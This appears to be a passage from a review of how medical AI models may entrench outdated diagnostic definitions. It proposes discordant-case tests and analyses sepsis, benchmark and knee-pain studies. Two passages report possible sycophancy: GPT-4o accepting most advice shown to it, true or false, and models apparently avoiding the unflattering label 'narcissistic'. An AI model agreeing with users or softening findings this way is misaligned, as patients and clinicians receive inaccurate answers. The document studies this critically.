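
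### When people respond to their diagnosis

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people, unlike cells, can change in response to being classified. Someone who receives a diagnosis may learn what it is supposed to involve, join others who have it and come to describe their experiences in its terms. Clinicians then see patients who differ from those the category was written to describe, and may have to revise it. Hacking called this the "looping effect". One of his main examples was multiple personality, now called dissociative identity disorder. Patients reported more and more separate personalities as the diagnosis became well known.

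AI could speed up the loop. A person who asks a chatbot about trouble concentrating may get the standard criteria for ADHD in reply. They may then repeat those phrases to a doctor, and an AI scribe may copy them into the note. Even a clinician who never used AI would then see patients who fit the current description unusually well. In the feedback calculation, *q* would change because the patients had changed, and diagnoses made without the model would no longer be an independent check.

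Looping can also undermine a category, as it did when gay activists organised partly in response to being called ill. A chatbot could spread criticism of a category as easily as its criteria. The looping effect is therefore a reason to expect AI to affect how people present themselves, but not to expect that it will always favour the existing boundary. The claim that AI contributes to looping is based on argument rather than evidence, and testing it would require comparing how patients who have and have not consulted a chatbot describe their symptoms.

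### One model in many hospitals

Hospitals disagree about many diagnoses, and some of that disagreement helps reveal weak diagnostic distinctions. For instance, the variation in autism diagnoses between centres became an argument for merging the old subtypes. If all the centres had relied on one model, their diagnoses would have agreed more closely, and the weakness of the distinctions between subtypes would have been harder to see.

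This effect could be large. In the earlier example, two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30 of 100 patients, with a kappa of 0.29. Suppose both use a model that diagnoses depression in 30 of the patients and agrees with each clinician only as well as they agree with each other. If each independently accepts the model's answer half the time, their kappa rises to 0.46. If they accept it three quarters of the time, their kappa rises to 0.69, which the DSM-5 investigators would have graded "very good". A committee that relied on kappa might conclude that the category had become much more reliable, even though nobody had learned anything about depression.

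Uniformity also has advantages. It reduces random disagreement, so a patient's diagnosis depends less on which clinic they visit. A shared model could even speed up a revision. After a threshold changes, a supplier could update every hospital in one day, while individual doctors may take years to change their habits. But if the supplier doesn't update the model, every hospital keeps the old boundary, leaving none that uses the new one for comparison.

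It is hard to say how close hospitals are to this situation. He and colleagues cite figures showing that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI linked to their record systems in 2024, and that 31.5% of hospitals had deployed generative AI. These figures don't measure how many hospitals share a model, or whether their diagnoses have become more alike. The effect on kappa follows from the arithmetic, but its size in practice is unknown.

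### Whether AI has delayed a real revision

None of the studies described here shows AI delaying a real revision. Van Oosterzee's claim about lock-in comes closest to addressing this. She supports it by pointing out that treatments, insurance systems and almost all research data on mental disorders are already organised around DSM categories. Models trained on those categories would add another dependency, which would plausibly make the categories harder to revise, but she offers no case in which a committee kept a category because models depended on it.

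Old labels also persist without AI, as the codes for homosexuality and Asperger's syndrome did, so researchers would need a comparison to attribute a delay in adopting a new one to AI. For example, if a health system adopts the proposed distinction between clinical and preclinical obesity, researchers could measure how quickly doctors begin to record it in hospitals whose software still predicts obesity from BMI, and in similar hospitals without such software.

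## Testing which definition a model has learned

To test whether one model lags behind a revision, a reviewer needs only the model, a set of patient records, and the old and new written definitions. This is easier than finding out whether AI has slowed revisions in general. Only the model's output on discordant cases, the patients whom the two definitions classify differently, can show which definition it learned.

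### The test in five steps

1. Establish what the labels recorded: who assigned them, in which years, from what information and under which version of the criteria.
2. Write each rival definition as an explicit rule that a program can apply, including what to do when a measurement is missing.
3. Apply both rules to patients whom the developer did not use for training, and collect those on whom the rules disagree.
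4. Run the model on all the patients, with the inputs and the cut-off that the hospital will use.
5. Report how often the model follows each rule on the discordant cases, separately from its accuracy on the rest.

Suppose a committee has revised a definition, and the old and new versions classify 60 of 1,000 test patients differently. The model errs on 28 of the other 940. Among the 60, its diagnosis matches the old definition for 48 patients and the new one for 12.

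| | Patients | Correct under the old rule | Correct under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions agree | 940 | 912 | 912 |
| Definitions disagree | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 (96.0%) | 924 (92.4%) |

The model follows the old rule for 80% of the patients whom the revision affected, but a buyer who saw only the 92.4% might well conclude that it had adapted to the revision. Sixty patients are a small sample, so the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 88%, but all of it is well above 50%. If there had been only 10 discordant patients and the model had followed the old rule for 8 of them, the interval would run from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to show whether the model favors the old rule.

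The overall scores hide the problem because the discordant cases are few. If *d* is the share of patients who are discordant and *f* is the share of those on whom a yes-or-no model follows the old rule, the gap between the two scores is

*d* × (2*f* − 1).

Here that is 0.06 × 0.6, or 3.6 percentage points. Even a model that followed the old rule every time would lose only 6 points. If a supplier publishes both scores and the number of discordant patients, a reviewer can also use the formula to calculate *f* without seeing individual records.

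Before concluding that a model has learned the old definition, the reviewer should check whether it simply diagnoses too readily. If the revision narrowed the category, all 60 discordant patients have the condition under the old definition but not the new one, so a model that diagnoses too readily will appear to follow the old one. The reviewer should therefore also look at patients who fall just outside both definitions. If the model diagnoses 80% of the discordant patients but only 10% of these, its threshold is close to the old boundary. If it diagnoses 75% of these, it is diagnosing most patients near the boundary whether or not they meet the old definition. When a revision moves some patients into the category and others out, the reviewer should report the two groups separately.

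### Auditing labels against expert readings

The first step can change what needs testing. MIMIC-CXR is a large public collection of chest X-rays whose labels come from software that reads the radiologists' reports. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review 2,160 of its studies directly. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080, and the collection's labels marked 14 of these. Agreement between the radiologists and the labels, measured by kappa, was 0.011, barely better than chance.

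Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues then checked the reports behind the 1,066 missed cases. In 55, the radiologist had explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart, and in the other 1,011 had not mentioned one. Hospital radiologists answer an urgent question and may leave out a finding that is stable or irrelevant to it. The label therefore recorded whether a radiologist thought the enlargement worth mentioning rather than whether the heart was enlarged. Agreement was better for fluid around the lungs, with a kappa of 0.319, so an audit of one label does not cover the others in a dataset.

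These figures don't estimate the error rate of the whole collection. The sample excluded portable X-rays and patients who had been in intensive care, and only 16 studies had a positive label. Exactly half of the sample had an enlarged heart, evidently by design. The expert reading is also open to dispute, since someone must decide how large a heart has to be to count as enlarged. But sorting the disagreements by cause is worth copying for any contested category, because explicitly denying a finding suggests that two doctors disagree about the patient, while leaving the finding out may reflect only a habit of record-keeping.

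### Sepsis under several rules

Sepsis suits the discordant-case test because no laboratory test confirms it and experts have written several rules for it that a program can apply. Under the 1991 rule, a patient had sepsis if doctors presumed an infection and at least two of four signs of inflammation, called the SIRS criteria, were present: abnormal temperature, fast heartbeat, fast breathing and an abnormal white-cell count. Many patients without an infection also meet the SIRS criteria.

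In 2016 an international task force published Sepsis-3, the third consensus definition of sepsis. It defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. In practice, a patient meets the definition if they have a suspected or confirmed infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 using measurements such as creatinine, bilirubin and platelets.

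Sepsis-3 was still the standard definition for adults in 2026, but the score used to apply it has changed. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) introduced new thresholds and took account of modern organ support. The newsletter *SOFA-2 Update* stresses that this is not a new definition of sepsis. The definition's wording is unchanged, but a program applies the score, so the update affects a model as any other revision would. For children, the definition itself changed in January 2024, when new criteria replaced a 2005 definition that had relied on inflammation, according to CIDRAP's *New pediatric sepsis criteria shift focus to organ dysfunction*.

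Clinical vocabularies are slow to adopt new definitions. SNOMED CT is a standard set of terms for health records. SNOMED's *Revision of Sepsis Modelling and Descriptions* (2026) asked for comments on aligning the vocabulary's sepsis terms with Sepsis-3, a definition published ten years earlier.

*A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* shows how many patients a revised definition can reclassify. In the same group of patients, 319 had sepsis under SIRS, 269 under Sepsis-3 with the original SOFA score, and 249 under Sepsis-3 with SOFA-2. Only 232 had it under both SIRS and Sepsis-3 with the original score, so those two definitions gave different results for 124 patients. The two versions of SOFA gave different results for just 20 (kappa 0.923). A hospital with this dataset could establish fairly well whether a model still follows SIRS, but 20 patients would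 give only a rough answer about whether it follows the original SOFA or SOFA-2. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* used a larger dataset of 134,528 admissions to Japanese intensive care units and found systematic shifts in individual patients' scores.

In the smaller dataset, SOFA-2 only removed patients, but *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* found that each version identified patients whom the other missed, mostly because of changes to the rules for breathing and kidney function. Patients whom only one version identified died significantly more often than those whom neither identified, so a model that follows the old score in these cases is still picking out some patients at higher risk. The new score also gives the maximum kidney points to anyone on renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis. Hospitals differ in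 when they start that treatment, so SOFA-2 could classify two similar patients differently.

### Equal accuracy on different patients

*Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* (Chaganti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two rules for labelling sepsis in 96,992 emergency patients from the MIMIC-IV database. The rules were Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, which a consortium funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for counting cases in old records. The Adult Sepsis Event requires stronger evidence of infection than Sepsis-3 does, normally a culture and at least four days of antibiotics, together with signs of organ failure such as a doubling of creatinine. Of the 10,175 patients who had sepsis under Sepsis-3, only 5,308 (52.2%) also had it under the Adult Sepsis Event.

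Chronic kidney disease, liver disease and bleeding were more common among the other 4,867. These conditions can raise the SOFA score without any infection. When the researchers turned the definition into code, they assumed a previous score of zero unless the record showed otherwise. This probably added to the problem, because long-standing organ damage could then count as new.

Chaganti and colleagues trained one model on each set of labels. Both reached an AUC of 0.88, meaning each had an 88% chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. At a specificity of 80%, the models detected 80.5% and 80.9% of cases. The researchers scored each model against its own labels, so readers can't tell from these figures that the two rules disagree about nearly half of the Sepsis-3 patients.

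A third model, which drew on both sets of labels, reached 0.90. When comparing groups of patients, Chaganti and colleagues kept only those on whom the two rules agreed. This makes the comparison fair but removes every discordant case. They also left more than 11,000 patients out of each set of labels because these patients did not meet the criteria but had a billing code for sepsis or a positive culture. Many of them would be hard for a doctor to classify too, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

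Developers who all use Sepsis-3 can still be predicting different things, because the definition does not specify when sepsis begins. Onset could be when the organs deteriorate, when doctors first suspect an infection, or whichever comes first. In experiments with three kinds of model on older intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital, the choice of onset time changed the AUC by up to 6 percentage points, while the choice of model changed it by 1 to 5 points when the onset time was fixed. The weakest model had a higher AUC on the onset time that was easiest to predict than the strongest model had on the hardest.

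Much of that difference came from which patients were included rather than from the models. The experimenters excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of arrival, so the patients excluded varied with the rule used to set the onset time. When they applied the strictest exclusions under every onset rule, the gaps in scores shrank. A buyer comparing two suppliers' scores therefore needs to know the onset rule and the exclusions as well as the name of the definition.

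A model can also match its definition closely and still flag sepsis later than clinicians would treat it. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, in *Sepsis Prediction Models are Trained on Labels that Diverge from Clinician-Recommended Treatment*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey can't show how many people without it would receive antibiotics if doctors always treated that early. But a reviewer could add the clinicians' timing as another rule in step two.

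### Models that only rebuild the definition

Some models score well because their inputs contain everything the definition uses. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) demonstrates this with records of 620 patients from a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim. The liver part of the SOFA score depends only on bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails. A model given the bilirubin level can reproduce the liver score perfectly without learning anything else about the patient.

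Their two-step detection procedure uses a generalised additive model, which predicts the label by adding up one curve for each input, so anyone can see what each input contributes.

1. Take the inputs that correlate most strongly with the label, fit models to different combinations of them, and choose the simplest one among those that fit best. A near-perfect fit from one or two inputs is suspicious.
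2. Add the remaining inputs. If their curves go flat, the first inputs define the label and do not merely help to predict it.

Bilirubin alone explained 100% of the variation in the liver score, while four other inputs together explained 26%. For Sepsis-3, the single input "suspected infection" explained 98%, compared with 6% for the inputs without it. The SOFA organ score dropped out, even though the definition is built around organ failure. Hagmann and colleagues attribute this to how ill the ward's patients were. Only 522 of 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2, so for these patients the definition in effect became "has an infection". A test comparing the old and new SOFA scores might find few cases in such a ward where they disagree, even if it found many elsewhere in the hospital.

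A reviewer can also use the procedure on a finished product without seeing its training data, by fitting the curves to the product's outputs. A neural network with 43 inputs predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy, and bilirubin alone explained 99% of the variation in its predictions. When the researchers replaced every bilirubin value with the average, the network predicted a score of 0 almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, roughly what it would get by always predicting 0.

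Hagmann and colleagues infer that the network had not learned any other signs of liver trouble. Their control makes this less certain. A second network, which they trained without bilirubin, also reached only 76%, perhaps because the other inputs contained little to learn.

The curve is the most useful output for checking a revised definition. In these experiments it rose in steps at the official thresholds, one of which is 1.9 mg/dl. If a committee moved that threshold to 3 mg/dl and the curve fitted to a product still stepped up at 1.9, the reviewer would have good evidence that the product still followed the old definition, without collecting any discordant patients. This test works only when the defining measurements are among the inputs, so it is little help with scans or free text. A hospital that finds a model with these steps should ask why it needs one, since a few lines of code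 could apply the rule and would be far easier to change.

### Benchmarks of outdated medical knowledge

Researchers test language models with questions whose answers have changed, because the models have no single set of diagnostic labels to audit. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, DriftMedQA, from 195 recommendations in current HIV and diabetes guidelines. They wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each recommendation and used a language model to turn every version into 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290. They then asked seven models to accept or reject the advice in each scenario. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice.

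Wu and colleagues invented the outdated versions, so a model that accepts one may not be drawing on anything it learned in training. GPT-4o accepted most of what it was shown, true or false, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a reliance on old medicine. That tendency is also dangerous, but retraining on newer guidelines may not fix it.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on real changes in medical knowledge. Its dataset, MedChangeQA, consists of 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, changed its conclusion, such as whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The models had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time.

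Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. But with three possible answers, random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time, and two of the models matched the latest answers better than the old ones. Their evidence about the cause is stronger. They searched the public training data of one model, OLMo 2, and found that the titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones. This supports the suspicion that an old definition may appear more often than its replacement in a model's training data.

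On TempoMed-Bench, the newest of the three benchmarks, however, both GPT-5 and the small model Llama-3.2-3B chose current recommendations more often than superseded ones when asked about the current guideline. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected successive guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 questions about the differences. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1%. If we count only the answers that match one of the two versions, as in the discordant-case test, GPT-5 chose the superseded version about 18% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B about 34%.

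Guan and colleagues then asked the models what the earlier guideline, identified by year, had recommended. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of the models' accuracy on current guidance. The researchers suggest that training may have made the models forget older knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the models ignore the year and give the current answer, since a model that always did this would score zero on the historical questions.

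The models were not fully up to date either. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Newer guidelines have had less time to accumulate citations and discussion, which would explain the gradual decline. The results suggest that a language model is most reliable on guidance that is current and has been so for some years, and less reliable just after a revision, when a hospital most needs to know which version the model is giving.

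In a further experiment, the models had trouble judging whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at the right time for only 3.6% of the guideline changes, and 78% of its answer patterns were inconsistent. The standard was strict, because a model had to answer consistently about two statements across 27 years.

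Search tools did not always help. One set raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidance and from 37.7% to 51.9% on superseded guidance. Another set lowered its accuracy on current guidance to 76.6%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had retrieved the right guideline, but also other documents that may have conflicted with it. GPT-5, released in 2025, was the strongest model tested in any of these three benchmarks, and newer models may do better.

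### Diagnostic criteria remain untested

These benchmarks mainly test advice, such as which drug to give or whether a treatment works. A model could recommend the newest obesity drug and still diagnose obesity from body mass index alone. DriftMedQA comes closest to testing diagnosis, because 42 of its 195 pairs change a diagnostic or risk threshold, such as the blood-sugar level that counts as diabetes, but its "outdated" thresholds are invented. None of the three benchmarks measures whether a language model applies real diagnostic criteria that have since been replaced to a patient.

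Such a test would not be hard to build. Clinicians could describe patients whose diagnosis depends on which version of the definition is used: an adult with a stable blood pressure of 134/84, a child who met the old autism criteria but not the DSM-5 ones, or someone with a body mass index of 32 and no impairment. The tester would then give the model each case in three separate prompts. The first would request only a diagnosis, to reveal the model's default. The second would include the full text of the current criteria, to check whether a hospital can correct that default by instruction. The third would request a diagnosis under the old criteria, a skill that matters to anyone who uses the model to interpret old records.

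The descriptions should come from clinicians' notes where possible. If a language model writes them, it may use stock phrases from one set of criteria and so reveal the answer.

### Borderline and narcissistic personality disorder

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for diagnoses without offering a list to choose from. It used transcripts of life-story interviews with seven people in Poland. Three had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions, relationships and self-image. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves grandiosity and a need for admiration. The seventh had neither. Sixteen models assessed each transcript three times, and six experienced clinicians assessed each once.

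| | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases recognised | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| Narcissistic cases recognised | 3.5% | 33.3% |

The 3.5% is five correct answers out of 144, all from two Gemini models. Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models avoided the word. "Narcissist" is an insult in everyday speech, and developers train models to be agreeable, so models may be less likely to apply it to someone telling their own story. As evidence, the researchers point out that the models rated the severity of the narcissistic patients' disorder correctly in 41% of attempts, compared with 22% for the clinicians, so the models had apparently detected that something was wrong without naming it.

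That is compatible with avoidance, but also with a model that detects impairment and can't identify what kind it is. The clinicians had not been trained to flatter a user, and they still missed two thirds of the narcissistic cases. The models also gave 54 diagnoses of avoidant personality disorder, which none of the seven people had, and more than a quarter of their borderline diagnoses were wrong. "Borderline" is also an unflattering label, and its overuse fits another suggestion in the paper, that the models favour a disorder with an unusually large literature.

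The choice of classification could also be part of the explanation, since the reference diagnoses followed the ICD-10. The ICD-11 replaced most of the separate personality disorders with a severity rating and a description of traits. It kept an optional label for a borderline pattern but none for a narcissistic one, so a model that had learned the ICD-11 would name borderline and not narcissism. But the ICD-11 also has no separate avoidant disorder, so the 54 avoidant diagnoses are hard to explain this way.

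Drożdż and colleagues did not directly test whether the word "narcissistic" affected the models' diagnoses. A simple test would give the models the criteria for each disorder under neutral names, such as "pattern A" and "pattern B", and compare the results with those under the usual names. If the models recognised far more narcissistic patients when the name was hidden, the word would be the likely cause. Rewriting the transcripts in the third person would show whether the models' reluctance depends on speaking to the patient. Either experiment would need many more than three narcissistic patients. Without these tests, avoidance of a value-laden word is a plausible guess, and the sample is so small that even the size of the gap is uncertain.

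### How these tests can mislead

A discordant-case test can go wrong in several ways, some of which make a model look more current than it is.

- The question may name the definition. Asking whether a patient meets the DSM-5 criteria tests whether the model can apply the DSM-5, not what it does when a doctor simply asks for a diagnosis. TempoMed-Bench names the guideline and its year, so it doesn't measure the default.
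- The record may contain traces of an earlier decision. Programs usually infer a suspected infection from antibiotics and cultures, so a doctor who applied an older rule has already influenced both the inputs and the Sepsis-3 label.
- Missing measurements can create false disagreements. MIMIC-IV lacks coma scores for emergency patients, so Chaganti and colleagues had to leave the nervous system out of the SOFA score. Some patients may have missed the threshold only for that reason.
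- The model may already have seen the cases. Textbooks and guidelines often illustrate a new definition with a patient near the boundary, and a language model can reproduce the printed answer without being able to apply the rule to anyone else.
- Repeated runs are not extra patients. The 144 attempts at narcissistic personality disorder concerned three people, and a confidence interval that treated them as 144 independent cases would be much too narrow.
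- The cut-off affects the result. Lowering it makes a model follow whichever definition is broader, so the reviewer should repeat the test at every cut-off the hospital might use.

When a category is contested but nobody has revised it, neither definition is the old one, so a high score for following either does not mean the model has passed. For obesity, a supplier could report that its model follows the 2025 commission for 70% of the patients the two definitions classify differently, and the European framework for the other 30%. A hospital could then check whether that matches the definition its doctors have chosen.

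## Choosing what the model should predict

A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing a suitable target, the quantity the model learns to predict. The recorded diagnosis is only one option. For example, doctors use X-rays to grade knee osteoarthritis, the wearing down of the joint, on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no visible damage) to 4 (severe damage). A developer could use the same X-rays to train a model to predict that grade, the width of the gap between the bones, the pain the patient reports, or whether a surgeon replaces the knee within five years.

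| Target | Example for a painful knee | What it keeps open | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded category | Diagnosis of osteoarthritis | Nothing | Little, as records already contain it | The definition changes |
| Measurements, with the cut-off applied afterwards | Width of the joint space | Where to put the cut-off | Consistent measuring | A new definition needs something nobody measured |
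| A later outcome or response to treatment | Knee replacement within five years | Who counts as ill today | Years of follow-up | Treatment under the old label changed the outcome |
| The patient's own report | Pain score | Whether doctors look for the right signs | Repeated questionnaires | Reports also depend on things the model can't see |
| Graded symptom dimensions | Separate scores for pain, stiffness and mobility | How many categories to make, and where | Longer assessments | Somebody needs a yes or a no |
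| Several definitions side by side | Osteoarthritis by X-ray and by symptoms | The choice between known definitions | A set of labels for each | A further definition appears |
| Groups found by computer without labels | Patients with similar records | The number and make-up of the groups | Large and varied data | No right answer exists to check against |

### Categories, measurements and rival definitions

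For a settled condition, the recorded category is often the right target as well as the easiest to obtain. A model that fills in billing codes has to predict the code, even if people dispute the definition. But high accuracy does not guarantee that a model is unbiased. The RSNA Daily Bulletin describes models that diagnosed knee osteoarthritis accurately overall but showed bias by sex and, to a lesser extent, by race.

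Predicting a measurement leaves the cut-off to be chosen later. Suppose a model estimates a patient's usual systolic blood pressure as 132, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. The chance that the true value is at least 140 is then 16%, and the chance that it is at least 130 is 60%. The same model can serve a hospital that uses the European threshold of 140 and one that uses the American threshold of 130. The developer has to report the uncertainty along with the estimate, because comparing 132 alone with either threshold would give a yes or no without showing how likely that answer is to be wrong.

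This works only if the new definition uses recorded information. For instance, a 2018 rule requires NIFTP, a thyroid tumour no longer called cancer, to contain no papillae. A database of nuclear scores was no help in applying that rule.

If the rival definitions are already known, a model can have a separate output for each. It could report that a patient has obesity under the European framework and preclinical obesity under the 2025 commission's. However, Grote and Keeling (2022) warn in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* that clinicians who have to work with competing diagnostic standards may make more mistakes. They were discussing separate algorithms for different groups of patients, but showing two definitions on one screen could also confuse clinicians and lead to mistakes. To avoid this, a hospital could show only the definition it has adopted and store the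 other result for research and later revisions.

### New names for old tumours

A model can also help apply a new diagnostic boundary to old cases. In *Deep learning prediction of BRAF-RAS gene expression signature*, Dolezal, Trzcinska and colleagues (2020) trained an image model on slides of 115 thyroid tumours from the University of Chicago, 47 of which pathologists had diagnosed as NIFTP. On tumours held back from training, the model classified 89.4% of the NIFTPs and about 10% of the other tumours as NIFTP. They then applied it to 497 tumours in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive whose thyroid labels predate NIFTP. Of the tumours the archive listed as the follicular variant of papillary carcinoma, the model classified 71.7% as NIFTP.

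No pathologist had rediagnosed the archive under the new criteria, so the researchers compared the model's predictions with the tumours' gene activity. NIFTPs often carry mutations in the RAS gene family, while ordinary papillary carcinomas more often have a BRAF mutation. The model had evidently learned something about the tumours' biology, because it classified as NIFTP 89.7% of the follicular tumours with RAS-like gene activity and 10.5% of those with BRAF-like activity.

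The model also labelled far too many tumours as NIFTP. The paper tabulates mutations for 467 of the archived tumours, and the model labelled 172 of these (37%) as NIFTP. Estimates of NIFTP's true share of papillary carcinomas range from about 6% to 19%. Fifty-nine of the 172 had a BRAF mutation, and the most common BRAF mutation rules out NIFTP under the 2018 criteria.

Part of the reason is that the model could not assess the tumour's capsule. It examined small tiles at a fixed magnification, and pathologists' pen marks on the glass obscured the edges. Its training set also had no class for encapsulated tumours that had begun to invade, which look much like NIFTP on the inside. Dolezal and colleagues describe the model as a first pass and do not think it could make the diagnosis alone. A hospital could reasonably use such a tool to decide which old slides a pathologist should re-examine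 first, but not to assign the new labels.

They trained their second model on the archive to predict a gene-activity score, from BRAF-like to RAS-like, without using any diagnosis. They then ran it on the Chicago slides, where the predicted score distinguished NIFTP from papillary carcinoma with a sensitivity of 97.9% and a specificity of 96.6%. These figures are better than those of the model trained on the diagnosis, although the comparison is a little unfair because they leave out the seven benign adenomas, which all had RAS-like scores too. A model trained on this score before 2016 would not have needed retraining when pathologists renamed the tumour. The only tumour labelled NIFTP that had a clearly BRAF-like score turned out on review to contain papillae, which rules out NIFTP under the 2018 criteria.

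### Pain instead of the X-ray grade

The best-known attempt to replace a doctor's grade with the patient's own report is a study of knee pain. Black Americans with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays have the same grade. Many researchers inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Another possible explanation is that the grade misses damage that matters in patients unlike the white British populations in which Kellgren and Lawrence developed it in the 1950s. In 2021 a team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested this second explanation by training a neural network to predict reported pain directly from the X-ray.

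The data came from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. X-rays from up to five visits per person gave 36,369 observations of single knees. At each visit, participants also answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. Their answers gave a score from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). The team trained the network on 2,877 of the participants and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

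| Comparison of Black patients with all others | Gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for severity | 10.6 points | |
| Patients with the same X-ray grade | 9.7 points | 9% (95% interval 3% to 16%) |
| Patients with the same severity according to the network | 6.1 points | 43% (33% to 56%) |

The share of a gap "explained" is the proportion by which it shrinks, which for the network is (10.6 − 6.1) / 10.6. The network also explained more of the gap between poorer and richer patients (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between patients with and without a college degree (30%, compared with 8%).

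The team showed that the network also predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it had found some real signal, but this doesn't establish how much of the 43% came from that signal. Some of it could have come from the network recognising patients' race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients, which would shrink the gap without revealing any damage.

The team also retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn from them that race and pain go together. It still explained roughly 20% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the X-ray grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. These networks may have learned signs of damage that are more common in Black patients' knees, or they may partly have learned to recognise race.

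The network left more than half of the racial gap unexplained and accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, therefore overstated the result when it presented the study as a definitive answer to whether the pain comes from the knee. Grote and Keeling point out that the team offered no causal explanation, and nobody could say which features of the knee the network was using. According to a commentary from the UNC School of Medicine, reducing the disparity also means addressing psychological and social causes, including stress caused by racism.

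The choice of target could affect who gets surgery. The team counted the knees that combined severe pain with severe damage, as a rough guide to who might be offered a knee replacement. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% when the X-ray grade measured the damage to 22% when the network did. This was a simulation, so it can't show whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

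Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained networks on X-rays from the same research programme. They cropped each image tightly around the joint so that the networks could not pick up marks peculiar to one clinic. Their network explained 14% of the variation in pain, close to the original result, and identified 404 of the 710 painful knees with a grade of 0. But they did not examine the racial gap, and since they used the same cohort, their work doesn't show that the finding would hold elsewhere.

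Their results also show how weak such predictions are for a single patient. They report that a version of the model was 96% accurate at identifying severe pain, defined as a score below 50, but a program that always answered "no" would have been just as accurate. At the standard cut-off, this version found 4 of the 472 knees with severe pain.

*Assessment of knee pain from MR imaging using a convolutional Siamese network* uses a model to compare a person's painful knee with their other, painless one. Because both knees belong to the same person, race, income and stress can't account for the difference. In about 86% of the cases that the model got right, radiologists found fluid and inflammation in the areas most associated with pain. This supports the idea that scans contain signs of pain and suggests that inflammation may be one of them, although it doesn't establish that inflammation explains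 the racial gap.

Predicting pain has therefore been more useful for criticising the old grade than for replacing it. A network trained to reproduce the grade could not have shown that the grade was incomplete.

### A blocked artery instead of an ECG pattern

Cardiologists have used the same approach to challenge a category that determines emergency treatment. Doctors check a heart-attack patient's ECG for ST elevation, a rise in one segment of the trace. If the segment rises far enough in neighbouring leads, the patient is diagnosed with a STEMI and normally goes straight to a procedure that reopens the artery. The rule is meant to find people with a completely blocked artery, but about a quarter of heart-attack patients who don't meet it turn out to have one. Critics want to replace STEMI with "occlusion myocardial infarction", a category defined by whether the artery is blocked.

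Some developers have therefore trained models on ECGs labelled by what doctors found at angiography, an X-ray of the arteries taken with dye. A 2024 evaluation in the *European Heart Journal – Digital Health* tested one such model on 2,222 patients, 21.6% of whom had an occlusion. The model detected 80.6% of occlusions, compared with 73.0% for ECG experts and 32.5% for the STEMI criteria. Its specificity was 93.7%, compared with 97.7% for the STEMI criteria. In 1,000 such patients, the model would find about 104 more occlusions than the STEMI criteria and raise about 31 more false alarms. Most people would accept that trade-off, but doing so still requires a judgement about how many unnecessary emergency procedures are acceptable to avoid missing one occlusion.

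The angiogram is a better target than the ECG rule because it shows what the rule is meant to detect. But it isn't independent of the rule, because patients who don't meet the STEMI criteria often wait longer for an angiogram or never have one, and a clot can dissolve before the angiogram. The evaluation also counted arteries that were narrowed rather than closed if they needed urgent treatment, and a cardiologist has to judge whether they do.

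Better detection does not prove that patients do better. In ARISE, a randomised trial in Taiwan, AI alerts cut the median time from arrival in the emergency department to treatment from 96 minutes to 82. But the model detected STEMI, so the trial tested a faster way of applying the old category. To justify replacing that category, researchers need to randomise patients or hospitals to the old diagnostic rule or the new one and compare deaths and heart damage.

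### When treatment has changed the outcome

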